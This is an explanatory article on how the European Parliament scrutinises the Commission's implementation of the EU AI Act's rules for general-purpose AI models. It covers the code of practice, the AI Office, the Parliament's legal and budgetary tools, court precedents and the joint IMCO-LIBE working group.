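# The European Parliament's scrutiny of the AI Act's implementation and the code of practice for general-purpose AI

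## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and who applies them

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and sets stricter rules for riskier ones. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Examples include the large language models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted the Act in 2024, but the European Commission applies the chapter on models through its AI Office. Much of the practical detail is in a code of practice, a voluntary document on which the Parliament had no vote. Members of the Parliament have tried since 2024 to influence both the code and the Commission's enforcement.

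### How the EU made the law

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and later oversees how companies and governments apply them. EU citizens directly elect the members of the Parliament, while the Council is made up of ministers from the member states' governments. Both can amend a proposal, which becomes law only when they have approved the same text. The opening pages of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act, list a Commission proposal, a position of the Parliament on 16 June and a Council decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July.

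The Parliament does most of its work on a proposal in committees. Two committees led on the AI Act, IMCO (internal market and consumer protection) and LIBE (civil liberties, justice and home affairs). A committee gives each proposal to one member, the rapporteur, who drafts the Parliament's changes and negotiates on Parliament's behalf. The other political groups each name a shadow rapporteur, who follows the proposal and negotiates over its wording. Because two committees led on the AI Act, it had co-rapporteurs, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache. In June 2023 the full Parliament backed their version by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

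Codes of practice for general-purpose models entered the Act during the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle on a common text. Neither the Parliament nor the Council had proposed them. They apparently go back to a November 2023 paper in which the French, German and Italian governments argued that model developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct instead of facing untested rules. The trilogue left no public record, so outsiders cannot tell who traded what for the codes. The Parliament voted for the final text, including the codes, and later put much effort into trying to influence them.

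### What providers of models must do

The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company is based, though a provider from outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative inside it. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

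Every provider has four main duties under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text:

- It must write and update technical documentation on the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this to the AI Office or national authorities when they ask.
- It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act.
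- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the notices by which rights-holders reserve their works from text and data mining.
- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

The training summary is the only document that providers must publish. The technical documentation goes to the authorities, who must keep it confidential, and the article gives members of the Parliament no right to see it. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties unless it is a model with systemic risk.

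Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with the most capable models. *Article 55* gives providers of these models four further duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

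The AI Act states the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in a single sentence. It does not list the risks, define what level of risk is too high, or specify whether an outsider must check the provider's work. Someone had to fill those gaps before companies could comply or regulators could object, which is why the code of practice attracted so much lobbying.

### How a model comes to count as one with systemic risk

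A model can enter the group in two ways. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure in the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The second way is for the Commission to decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, even if its training stayed below that threshold. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which the Commission says include the number of users, the model's scalability and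 its access to tools.

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, so the notice can come before training has finished. In the same notice, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model itself if it learns of one that the provider did not report. A provider whose model was designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. The Commission must ensure that an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk is public, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

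The Commission makes all these decisions about individual models. The Parliament has a say only if the Commission wants to change the rules themselves, by moving the 10^25 threshold or amending Annex XIII. The Commission must make such changes through a delegated act, which either the Parliament or the Council can block.

### What a code of practice is, and what signing one gives

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Office may invite model providers and national authorities to help draft them, and civil society organisations, industry, academics and other experts "may support the process". The article does not mention the Parliament. Member states are involved through the AI Board, on which each has one representative. The Commission judges whether a code covers the legal duties, and since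 the 2026 amendment it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules itself by implementing act, which the Parliament cannot veto.

Independent experts chosen by the Commission drafted the code of practice, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only providers of general-purpose models can sign it. Those whose models carry no systemic risk may limit themselves to the parts that correspond to Article 53.

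Providers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission has also announced that it will check signatories mainly on whether they keep to the code, while other providers may face more requests for information. During the first year, the AI Office would assume that signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments were acting in good faith.

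The AI Act also binds companies that do not sign the code of practice. Euronews (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Meta declined, so it has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the same duties, and the Commission decides whether those means are good enough. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to do the same for its transparency and copyright duties.

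Signing the code also gives a company less legal protection than the Commission's presentation might suggest. EU product law often relies on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning the regulator must assume the company complies unless it can show otherwise. A code of practice carries no such presumption, so the Commission can find that a company that fully follows the code still doesn't comply with the Act. For this reason, the European Parliament and Council described the codes in the 2026 amendment as having "limited legal effect".

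The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a briefing for members of the Parliament, also notes that the Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but that only standards create the presumption of conformity, and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The Act allows providers to rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published", which may take years. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023, the standards bodies missed two deadlines, and the first standard came out in October 2026. At that pace, a request for general-purpose models made today would produce nothing before 2030. For the foreseeable future, the code is the most detailed account of what the Act requires for these models, although it does not bind providers that have not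 signed it.

### When the rules took effect

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act in its Official Journal; it enters into force on 1 August |
| 2 May 2025 | The legal deadline for the code of practice passes without a code |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code |
| 1 August 2025 | The AI Office and the AI Board publish their assessment of the code as adequate |
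| 2 August 2025 | The duties of model providers begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

For a year, nobody could fine providers for breaching their duties. The AI Office spent that year collecting information and holding what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. The Commission still regards the dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its other powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

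### Why it matters that the AI Office is part of the Commission

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission has exclusive competence for general-purpose models. The Act often assigns tasks to the AI Office, which has no legal existence of its own. Under Article 3(47), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, every reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission.

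Early in 2023 Benifei and Tudorache proposed an office with its own legal personality, funding and staff, independent but accountable to the Parliament and the Council, as PYMNTS reported in *MEPs Push for New Office to Enforce the EU's AI Rulebook*. Conservative members and some governments had already resisted any AI enforcement agency, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments*. The Parliament kept the independent office in its position of June 2023, but the final Act did not include it.

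On model supervision, the Parliament has to deal with the Commission, which also has other aims for AI. With a separate agency, the Parliament could have questioned a director responsible only for supervising models and examined the agency's accounts separately. The Commission's AI Office has units for safety, compliance and "Excellence in AI and Robotics", and the Commission describes promoting an innovative AI ecosystem as part of the Office's job. Promotion and supervision can conflict. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a paper from the Parliament's research service, observed that the EU's priorities had moved towards competitiveness and simpler rules since the Act's adoption, just as the code was supposed to spell out the Act's rules. If the Commission treats a provider leniently, outsiders will struggle to tell whether its reasons were technical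 or political.

It is less clear that the Parliament's version would have produced a tougher regulator. In the Parliament's 2023 summary, the office's tasks were to advise, monitor, mediate between national authorities and coordinate joint investigations, but not to fine model providers. The existing Office can draw on the Commission's powers and lawyers, but its answers to the Parliament also come from the Commission. When Piotr Müller, a Polish member, asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty, replied. She said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

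## What the Parliament can and cannot make the Commission do

Under the EU treaties, the Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign, amend its budget and take it to court. None of these powers lets members rewrite a code of practice or order the AI Office to investigate a company, and on individual decisions like these they can usually get no more than an answer to their questions.

Most votes in the Parliament need only a majority of the votes cast. Some need a majority of all 720 members, or 361 votes, so staying away has the same effect as voting against. The table gives the threshold for each instrument, with article numbers from the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. The framework agreement in the table sets out how the Parliament and the Commission work together.

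| Instrument | Article | Votes needed | What the Commission must do | What it can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 230 | None for a written question; a committee, a political group or 36 members for an oral question with debate | Reply | How much to reveal |
| Resolution | 231 (voting rule) | Majority of votes cast | Respond in writing within three months, under the framework agreement | Whether to do what the Parliament asks |
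| Request for legislation | 225 | 361 | Make a proposal or explain why not | Whether to propose anything, and what |
| Committee of inquiry | 226 | 180 members to request it, then a majority of votes cast | Supply documents and officials, unless secrecy rules prevent it | Whether to act on the findings |
| Motion of censure | 234 | Two-thirds of votes cast, including at least 361 members | Resign as a body | Nothing, though its past decisions stand |
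| Annual budget | 314 | 361 to amend the Council's position | Keep to the agreed amounts | How to use staff and money within each budget line |
| Discharge (approval of past spending) | 319 | Majority of votes cast | Supply information and follow up the Parliament's observations | Whether to stay in office after a refusal |
| Action for annulment | 263 | A committee's recommendation; the full Parliament can stop the case | Comply if the Court annuls the measure | What to put in its place |
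| Action for failure to act | 265 | As for annulment | Act, if the Court finds that it had a duty to | The content of the measure |

### Questions, requests and reports

A member can send up to 20 written questions in any three-month period. The Parliament's rules give the Commission six weeks to reply, or three for a priority question. Questions work best when they ask for a fact that the Commission has no strong reason to withhold, such as the number of AI Office staff, which Piotr Müller asked about. A member who asks whether the Office will investigate a named company can expect a much less informative answer.

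Resolutions carry more political weight because a majority supports them, but they do not bind the Commission. Under the rules reproduced in the European Parliament's *Report on the revision of the Framework Agreement* (2026), the Commission has to explain within three months what it has done about each specific request, including those it has rejected. In return, members will try not to ask questions about matters its reply has already covered.

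Under Article 225, the Parliament can also ask for a new law or a change to an existing one. It could, for instance, ask the Commission to propose a list of systemic risks for Article 55 of the AI Act. The Commission must reply within three months. It then has to make a proposal within a year, include one in its next annual programme, or give detailed reasons for doing neither. A successful request only starts the normal legislative process, in which the Council must also agree.

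Article 112 of the AI Act adds some reporting duties. Every year the Commission must assess whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and send its findings to the Parliament and the Council. By 2 August 2028 it must evaluate the AI Office, including whether the Office has enough powers and resources. By the same date it must report on energy-efficient general-purpose models and, as part of that work, consider binding measures. By 2 August 2029 it must review the whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency, which Benifei and Tudorache failed to get into the law.

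The Commission must take the Parliament's positions into account in its Article 112 reviews, and the 2026 amendment did not change that article. But Members may receive the first evaluation of the AI Office as late as two years after the Office's enforcement powers began, and Article 112 does not require the Commission to report on how it has treated any particular provider.

### Inquiries and censure

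A committee of inquiry investigates alleged breaches of EU law or maladministration in applying it. That would cover a claim that the AI Office had ignored evidence against a model provider. The committee cannot investigate facts that are before a court, so a provider's legal challenge could block part of its work.

The Parliament's committees of inquiry have weaker powers than those of many national parliaments. Under a 1995 decision that still governs them, the Commission chooses which of its officials appear, and they speak on its instructions. A committee can invite company executives but cannot punish them for refusing. It can still collect scattered evidence in one public report, which members could then use in a resolution or a court case.

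The Parliament can remove the Commission only by a motion of censure, which removes all the commissioners at once. Seventy-two members can table a motion, and it needs two-thirds of the votes cast to pass. In July 2025, 175 members voted for one and 360 voted against. It seems very unlikely that two-thirds would remove the Commission, and disrupt its work on trade, farming and foreign policy, over a chapter on AI models.

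Members can instead ask the Commission's president to withdraw confidence in one commissioner, who for AI would be Virkkunen. Under the framework agreement, the president must then either require that commissioner to resign or explain the refusal to the Parliament at its next session.

### Budget and discharge

The Parliament and the Council adopt the EU budget together each year. The Parliament can add money for AI supervision, or put part of the Commission's money in reserve until the Commission meets a condition. It can also reject the whole budget, in which case the EU runs each month on roughly a twelfth of the previous year's spending.

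The Parliament's power over the budget gives members limited influence over the AI Office, because the Commission decides how to distribute its officials among its departments, including the Office. Cutting the Office's funding would also weaken it as a supervisor, whereas its critics in the Parliament want it to be stronger.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added a sentence to the AI Act that entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement. The sentence gives no figure and is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". Members can quote it in budget negotiations, but they would struggle to prove in court that any particular number of staff was inadequate.

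In the discharge procedure, the Parliament decides whether to approve how the Commission spent a past year's budget. The Commission must supply the information that the responsible committee's chair requests for this purpose, so members could use the procedure to find out what the AI Office spent on model evaluations. Refusing discharge has no direct legal consequence, but it can be politically serious. The Parliament refused to approve the 1996 accounts, and Jacques Santer's Commission resigned in March 1999 as the dispute grew.

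### Going to court

The Parliament can ask the Court of Justice to annul a Commission measure on four grounds, which include lack of competence and breach of EU law. Unlike a company, it does not have to show that the measure affects it directly. It normally has two months to file the case. The Legal Affairs Committee recommends whether to sue, the Parliament's president files the case, and the full Parliament can later vote to drop it.

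Article 265 lets the Parliament sue the Commission for failing to act. The Parliament must first call on the Commission to act and then wait two months. If the Commission states its position in that time, even by refusing, the case usually cannot proceed. In October 2021 the Parliament sued the Commission for not applying a regulation that lets the EU withhold money from governments that breach the rule of law. It withdrew the case in 2022, after the Commission had started a procedure against Hungary, so there was no judgment, though the lawsuit may have added some pressure.

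A similar case about AI models would be harder to win. Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" request information, evaluate a model or fine its provider. Because using these powers is optional, a court can't easily find that the Commission has failed in a duty by not using them.

### Why the legal form of a decision matters

The Parliament's rights over the Commission's detailed rules depend on their legal form. These rights are strongest for delegated acts, which supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. The Commission can use delegated acts to change the compute threshold and Annex XIII, set methods for measuring compute and energy use, and update the contents of the technical documentation.

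Article 97 of the Act gives the Parliament and the Council three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another three. In the Parliament an objection needs 361 votes. An objection from either institution stops the measure, and members need not show that it is unlawful. They cannot amend it, however, and it takes effect if neither institution objects.

The Parliament can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time, again with 361 votes, although acts already in force stay in force. For general-purpose models, the power runs for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends, so members can reconsider it in spring 2029.

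Member states do most of the checking of implementing acts, which are meant only to apply a law uniformly. Under the examination procedure, which the AI Act often prescribes, a committee of national officials votes on the Commission's draft. Article 11 of Regulation 182/2011 lets the Parliament tell the Commission, by a majority of votes cast, that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers. The Commission must then review the draft and say whether it will keep, amend or withdraw it, but the objection does not bind it. Since 2015 the Parliament has passed dozens of such objections to authorisations of genetically modified crops, and the Commission has generally authorised the crops anyway.

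The Commission is now preparing an implementing act on the AI Office's enforcement proceedings about AI systems that the Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model. The act does not cover proceedings about models themselves. The 2026 amendment allows the Commission to use such an act to regulate companies' access to the case file and the time limits for enforcement.

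Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš broadly supported the draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, published in November 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. They asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment over time limits. Members of the Parliament who agree can write to the Commission or pass a resolution. Article 11 would not help them, because it applies only when a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, and a draft can have weak safeguards without doing so.

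Article 11 may not apply to this draft. Article 11 is part of a regulation on cases where member states control the Commission's implementing powers, and the new provision on access to files, Article 75d(3), does not mention the examination procedure. The AI Act's general committee rules may fill the gap, but this is open to dispute.

Guidelines and codes of practice are "soft law", meaning documents that influence behaviour without creating binding rules. The treaties give the Parliament no vote on them. But under point 55 of the framework agreement, in areas where the Parliament usually helps make the law, the Commission should use soft law only where justified and after giving the Parliament a chance to express its views. The Commission must then explain in detail how it took those views into account. Under point 16, it must also provide information about its meetings with national experts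 on soft law, and it may invite the Parliament's experts if the Parliament asks.

The European Parliament approved the revised agreement by 446 votes to 100, with 72 abstentions. The European Commission (2026) dates the agreement to 12 May 2026. The 2010 agreement stated the commitment on soft law in almost the same words, so the commitment already applied while experts were drafting the code in 2024 and 2025.

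It is unclear how far the agreement's duty to explain applied to the code. The Commission could argue that the duty arises only when it "adopts its proposal", and that it adopted nothing because it had merely organised the work of outside experts. The Parliament could reply that the Commission chose the experts, published the result and announced that it would use the code to supervise companies, which looks very much like using soft law. The two institutions also declared in the agreement that it does not affect their powers under the treaties, so a breach would give members good grounds for complaint but probably not a veto.

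### One decision in four legal forms

The third draft of the code, in March 2025, came close to letting providers of the most capable models choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, so making the assessment optional would narrow a duty that the Parliament voted for.

The Commission would be unlikely to try this by delegated act. The Parliament could stop the act with 361 votes. The Parliament could also sue, because none of the Act's delegated powers covers the duty to assess risks, and the treaty reserves the essential elements of a law for the legislature.

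An implementing act would be easier to adopt. The Commission would have to find the code inadequate and then set common rules itself. The Parliament could object under Article 11, but the Commission could keep its text if enough member states supported it in the committee. Members would then have two months to go to court, and they would have a good case because an implementing act may not change the law it implements.

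The Parliament would have no vote on a guideline and no formal right to object to the draft. It could invoke the framework agreement, question Virkkunen and pass a resolution. Article 55 would still impose the duty, but companies could reasonably base their plans on the guideline. EU courts expect the Commission to follow its own published guidelines or give good reasons for departing from them, so the Commission would find it awkward to fine a provider for conduct it had called acceptable.

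If the change were made through a code of practice, outside experts would write it, companies would sign the code and the Commission would assess it. The Parliament would have even less to object to, because the wording would not formally come from the Commission. A future Commission could still decide that a signatory had breached Article 55 of the AI Act.

In all four cases, companies might skip the assessment if they expected no penalty. The Parliament's power to prevent this weakens across the cases from a veto to a request for an explanation, and the Commission has considerable influence over which form it uses.

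### What the 2026 amendment did to Article 56

The original AI Act contained two ways to make the code's content more formal. Article 56(6), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act did not specify what this would mean for a company that had refused to sign. The Commission would have had to use the examination procedure, so member states would have voted and the Parliament could have used Article 11.

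The 2026 amendment deleted the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by implementing act. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that such approval was not strictly necessary, given the codes' limited legal effect. The Commission now only assesses a code and publishes the result.

This is simpler for companies, but it removed the only step at which a finished code could have become a formal Commission measure. The Parliament could have objected before such a measure was adopted, and the measure would have been a clear target for a lawsuit afterwards. The right to object was small, since the Commission could have ignored an objection or never proposed general validity at all, but members had few rights over the code to begin with.

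The Commission still has the fallback power, under Article 56(9), to set common rules itself. As *Article 56* is worded, the deadline of 2 August 2025 seems to apply only to finishing a code, so the Commission could still use the power if it later found that the code had become inadequate. Unlike the code, such rules could bind Meta and other companies that did not sign. The Parliament cannot start this process. It can argue that the code is inadequate, but the Commission decides, and finding the code inadequate would mean rejecting a document it has spent a year asking companies to sign.

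### Could the Parliament challenge the code in court?

The Parliament probably cannot challenge the code of practice directly before the EU Court of Justice. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers measures by EU institutions that have legal effects, and excludes recommendations and opinions. The code meets neither condition, because independent experts wrote it and companies are free not to sign it.

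The leading judgment is Belgium v Commission (C-16/16 P), from 2018, in which Belgium asked the Court to annul a Commission recommendation on online gambling. Belgium argued that the Commission had no power to issue the recommendation and had upset the balance between the institutions. The Parliament would make much the same argument against a code that rewrote the AI Act. The Court looked at the recommendation's wording, content and context and found that the Commission had not intended it to be binding. It therefore refused to hear the case, despite the alleged abuse of power.

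The Court did leave an exception for a text that is a recommendation only in name. In France v Commission (C-57/95), decided in 1997, it had annulled a communication on pension funds because the Commission was using it to impose new obligations. The Commission had issued the communication after member states failed to agree on a directive with similar rules. This is the best precedent for challenging soft law, but it fits the AI code badly. Critics in the Parliament mostly complain that the code is too weak, and it is harder to show that a voluntary document has binding effects when the objection is to what it leaves out.

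The Commission's assessment that the code is adequate would be a better target for a legal challenge, because it is the Commission's own measure and, since the amendment, a provider's right to rely on a code appears to depend on it. The Commission issued the assessment in August 2025 as an "opinion", a form of act that Article 263 excludes from review, though the Court considers what a measure does as well as its title. The time limit for challenging the assessment expired in autumn 2025. If the Commission assesses a revised code, the Parliament could challenge the new assessment, but the Court might not accept the case.

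The 2021 judgment in FBF (C-911/19) made it clearer that EU judges can review soft law indirectly, when a national court refers a question about it. A French banking federation had objected to guidelines from the European Banking Authority, which the French supervisor had said it would follow. The Court held that nobody could seek annulment of the guidelines under Article 263, because they were not binding. It still examined their validity because a French court had asked it to, and it upheld them.

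The Parliament cannot start a case of this kind. It can submit written observations if it considers that it has a particular interest, but someone else must first have a dispute in which the soft law matters. Such disputes arise fairly naturally over banking guidelines, because national supervisors apply them. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a dispute would probably have to arise another way, such as a copyright holder suing a provider in a national court. The judges would still have to accept that the code, or the Commission's assessment of it, counts as a measure of an EU institution.

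### The Ombudsman and the energy data

The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. The Parliament elects the Ombudsman, and a single member can submit a complaint without a vote. However, the environmental law group ClientEarth notes that the Ombudsman can make recommendations but not enforce them. In one case, the Ombudsman recommended only that the Commission assess whether it could release a report by the social media platform X on its compliance with EU digital rules. In February 2026 the Ombudsman expressed regret that the Commission had not followed the recommendation.

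The AI Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but the code of practice has an exemption for missing data. In late July, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, wanted the Commission to correct this in its assessment of the code. The Commission found the code adequate a few days later.

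Lagodinsky then complained to the Ombudsman that the exemption violated the Act and made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports the Commission's defence that it could only judge the code as a whole and could not amend it. If that is right, a weak clause can survive as long as the rest of the code is good enough, and an MEP who objects to it has nobody to ask for a correction.

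The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to justify this position and to address the energy exemption itself. She also asked how it would decide whether to give the code general validity, since Lagodinsky had suggested approving it by implementing act. The 2026 amendment abolished that option while the inquiry was open.

Anjinho closed the case on 8 October 2026. She encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy data, as the title of the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) indicates. That leaves the next step to the Commission, which could, without reopening the code, adopt a delegated act on how to measure a model's energy use. The Parliament could then vote on the delegated act.

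## The joint working group on the AI Act

Most of the treaty powers are too cumbersome for routine contact with the Commission, so in 2024 IMCO and LIBE set up a joint working group to follow how the Commission and the member states apply the AI Act. The group meets AI Office officials, regulators, companies and campaigners, mostly in private.

### How the two committees set it up

IMCO already had working groups on the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the conduct of the largest platforms. In July 2024, members decided to create a similar group for AI. *EU lawmakers approve working group to monitor AI law’s implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2024) describes the earlier groups as serving partly to keep political pressure on the Commission.

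Members also thought the Commission was not open enough about how it staffed the AI Office, and they were concerned about the role of civil society in applying the Act, according to CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation*.

The committees then needed three months to agree on who would take part. The June 2024 election had changed the Parliament's membership, and Tudorache, who had led on the Act for LIBE, was no longer a member. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *European Parliament working group on AI moves ahead amid political games* that by 12 September one committee had approved the group's composition and working method, while the other still had to replace some important members.

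The Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) also wanted to join. It had a reasonable claim because it handles copyright, the subject of one of model providers' four main duties. The request revived an older rivalry. Committees had already argued in 2021 over which of them should lead on the Act, Kroet recalled in *European Parliament's legal committee seeks involvement in AI group*. JURI got its place but had not yet picked a representative when the Parliament announced the co-chairs.

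Benifei was the obvious choice for IMCO, as the only one of the two original rapporteurs still in the Parliament. LIBE's coordinators, who lead for their political groups on the committee, approved the working group on 14 October. *European Parliament's civil liberty committee clears AI working group* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the favourite for LIBE's co-chair that day was Sophie Wilmès, a former Belgian prime minister. The post went to Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group who had entered the Parliament only in July, after serving in the Irish parliament (Kroet, *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*). The co-chairs were therefore a social democrat and a liberal, as the original rapporteurs had been.

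### Members, guests and meetings

Javier Zarzalejos, who chairs LIBE, described the group to visiting national parliamentarians in April 2026. Keuten (2026) summarised his account in *Échange interparlementaire*, a report for the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. The group's members come from IMCO and LIBE, and some of them negotiated the Act. Members from JURI and from the committees on industry and research (ITRE) and culture and education (CULT) join them. Zarzalejos said the group met every month.

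At the same event, McNamara said the working group had heard from AI Office staff, the drafters of the code of practice for general-purpose models, data protection authorities, standards bodies, industry, civil society and consumer representatives. The group had also met the drafters of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

The co-chairs report orally to the parent committees. Most of the dates below come from the group's page on the European Parliament website and from *Regulamento IA*, an earlier version of that page.

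| Date | Meeting or report |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2024 | First meeting, in Strasbourg, with the AI Office |
| 21 November 2024 | McNamara reports to LIBE |
| 4 and 11 December 2024 | Second meeting, and another planned for a week later |
| 12 December 2024 | Benifei reports to IMCO on the first draft of the code |
| 27 January 2025 | Benifei reports to IMCO on the Commission's guidelines |
| 6 and 19 February 2025 | Planned meetings on prohibited AI practices |
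| 18 February, 17 March, 28 April and 19 May 2025 | Reports to committee |
| 30 April and 17 June 2025 | Two meetings, covered in a single report |
| 24 September and 3 December 2025 | Reports to committee |
| 8 December 2025 | First exchange with national parliaments |
| 4 February 2026 | Meeting on the labelling code and the proposed amendment of the Act |
| 25 February 2026 | Report to committee |
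| 4 March 2026 | Meeting with the European Data Protection Supervisor |
| 15 April 2026 | Second exchange with national parliaments |

The Parliament lists five oral reports from January to May 2025, when experts were finishing the code, and four in the next nine months, which does not quite fit a monthly schedule. The group may have met more often than it reported, but the single report on the meetings of 30 April and 17 June suggests that meetings were sometimes more than a month apart.

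The working group met often, but members did not always see documents in time. In January 2025 the Commission was preparing guidelines on the AI practices that the Act bans. Benifei complained to IMCO that the process was not transparent and that the latest version was not available, Stieffatre reported in *European Parliament's monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources*. The working group planned to discuss the bans on 6 February, but the Commission published its guidelines on 4 February, so members could comment only on a finished text.

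Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, spoke at an ordinary meeting of the group in March 2026. His office also checks how EU institutions use AI. In his speech, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026) said that his office had asked the institutions to look for banned practices and that none had reported any. He had also found that their potentially high-risk systems were concentrated in security and justice work and in employment.

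Wiewiórowski credited the Parliament's help in the budget procedure for some of the new staff in his AI unit. In this case at least, the Parliament seems to have used its budget power to add staff to enforce the Act. The Parliament can do this more easily for the Supervisor, who has a separate section in the EU budget, than for the AI Office, whose staff the Commission allocates.

### What the group cannot do

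The coordinators of the IMCO and LIBE committees agreed to create the working group. Its stated purpose is "monitoring and scrutinizing" the Act's implementation and enforcement. It has no formal powers, so it cannot adopt a report or resolution on the Parliament's behalf or table an oral question for debate. To do any of these, members have to go through IMCO, LIBE or their political groups, or find enough colleagues to sign. Members can discuss a common position in the group, but a vote there would not be binding.

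The group also cannot summon anyone or demand documents, so it relies on invitations and requests. *European Parliament to remain 'alert' in AI Act’s early days* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that members used the first meeting to request a list of the people taking part in drafting the code. A company or official who declines to come faces bad publicity at most. This lack of power matters less with the Commission, which has many reasons to stay on good terms with the Parliament, than with a company based outside Europe.

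After the working group's first meeting, the French news site Electron Libre found it unclear how far the Parliament meant to influence the Commission's implementing acts. The group gave members no new rights over these acts, though they could learn about drafts and complain about them earlier.

The lack of a formal position also affects how members speak in public. When the code came out in July 2025, the Parliament issued a press release headed "Lead MEPs react", without presenting it as the working group's view. This lets the co-chairs respond within days, without negotiating every sentence with other parties, but the Commission can more easily treat what they say as the opinion of a few members.

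The public sees very little of the group's work. Kroet wrote that such groups mostly meet in private, with some public discussion during regular committee sessions. The Parliament's page offers recordings of the oral reports, press releases and a list of members, but no minutes. The oral reports can be very short. On 25 February 2026, IMCO spent at most seven minutes on the AI group before moving to the DMA group, judging by the starting times the Parliament gives for its recordings.

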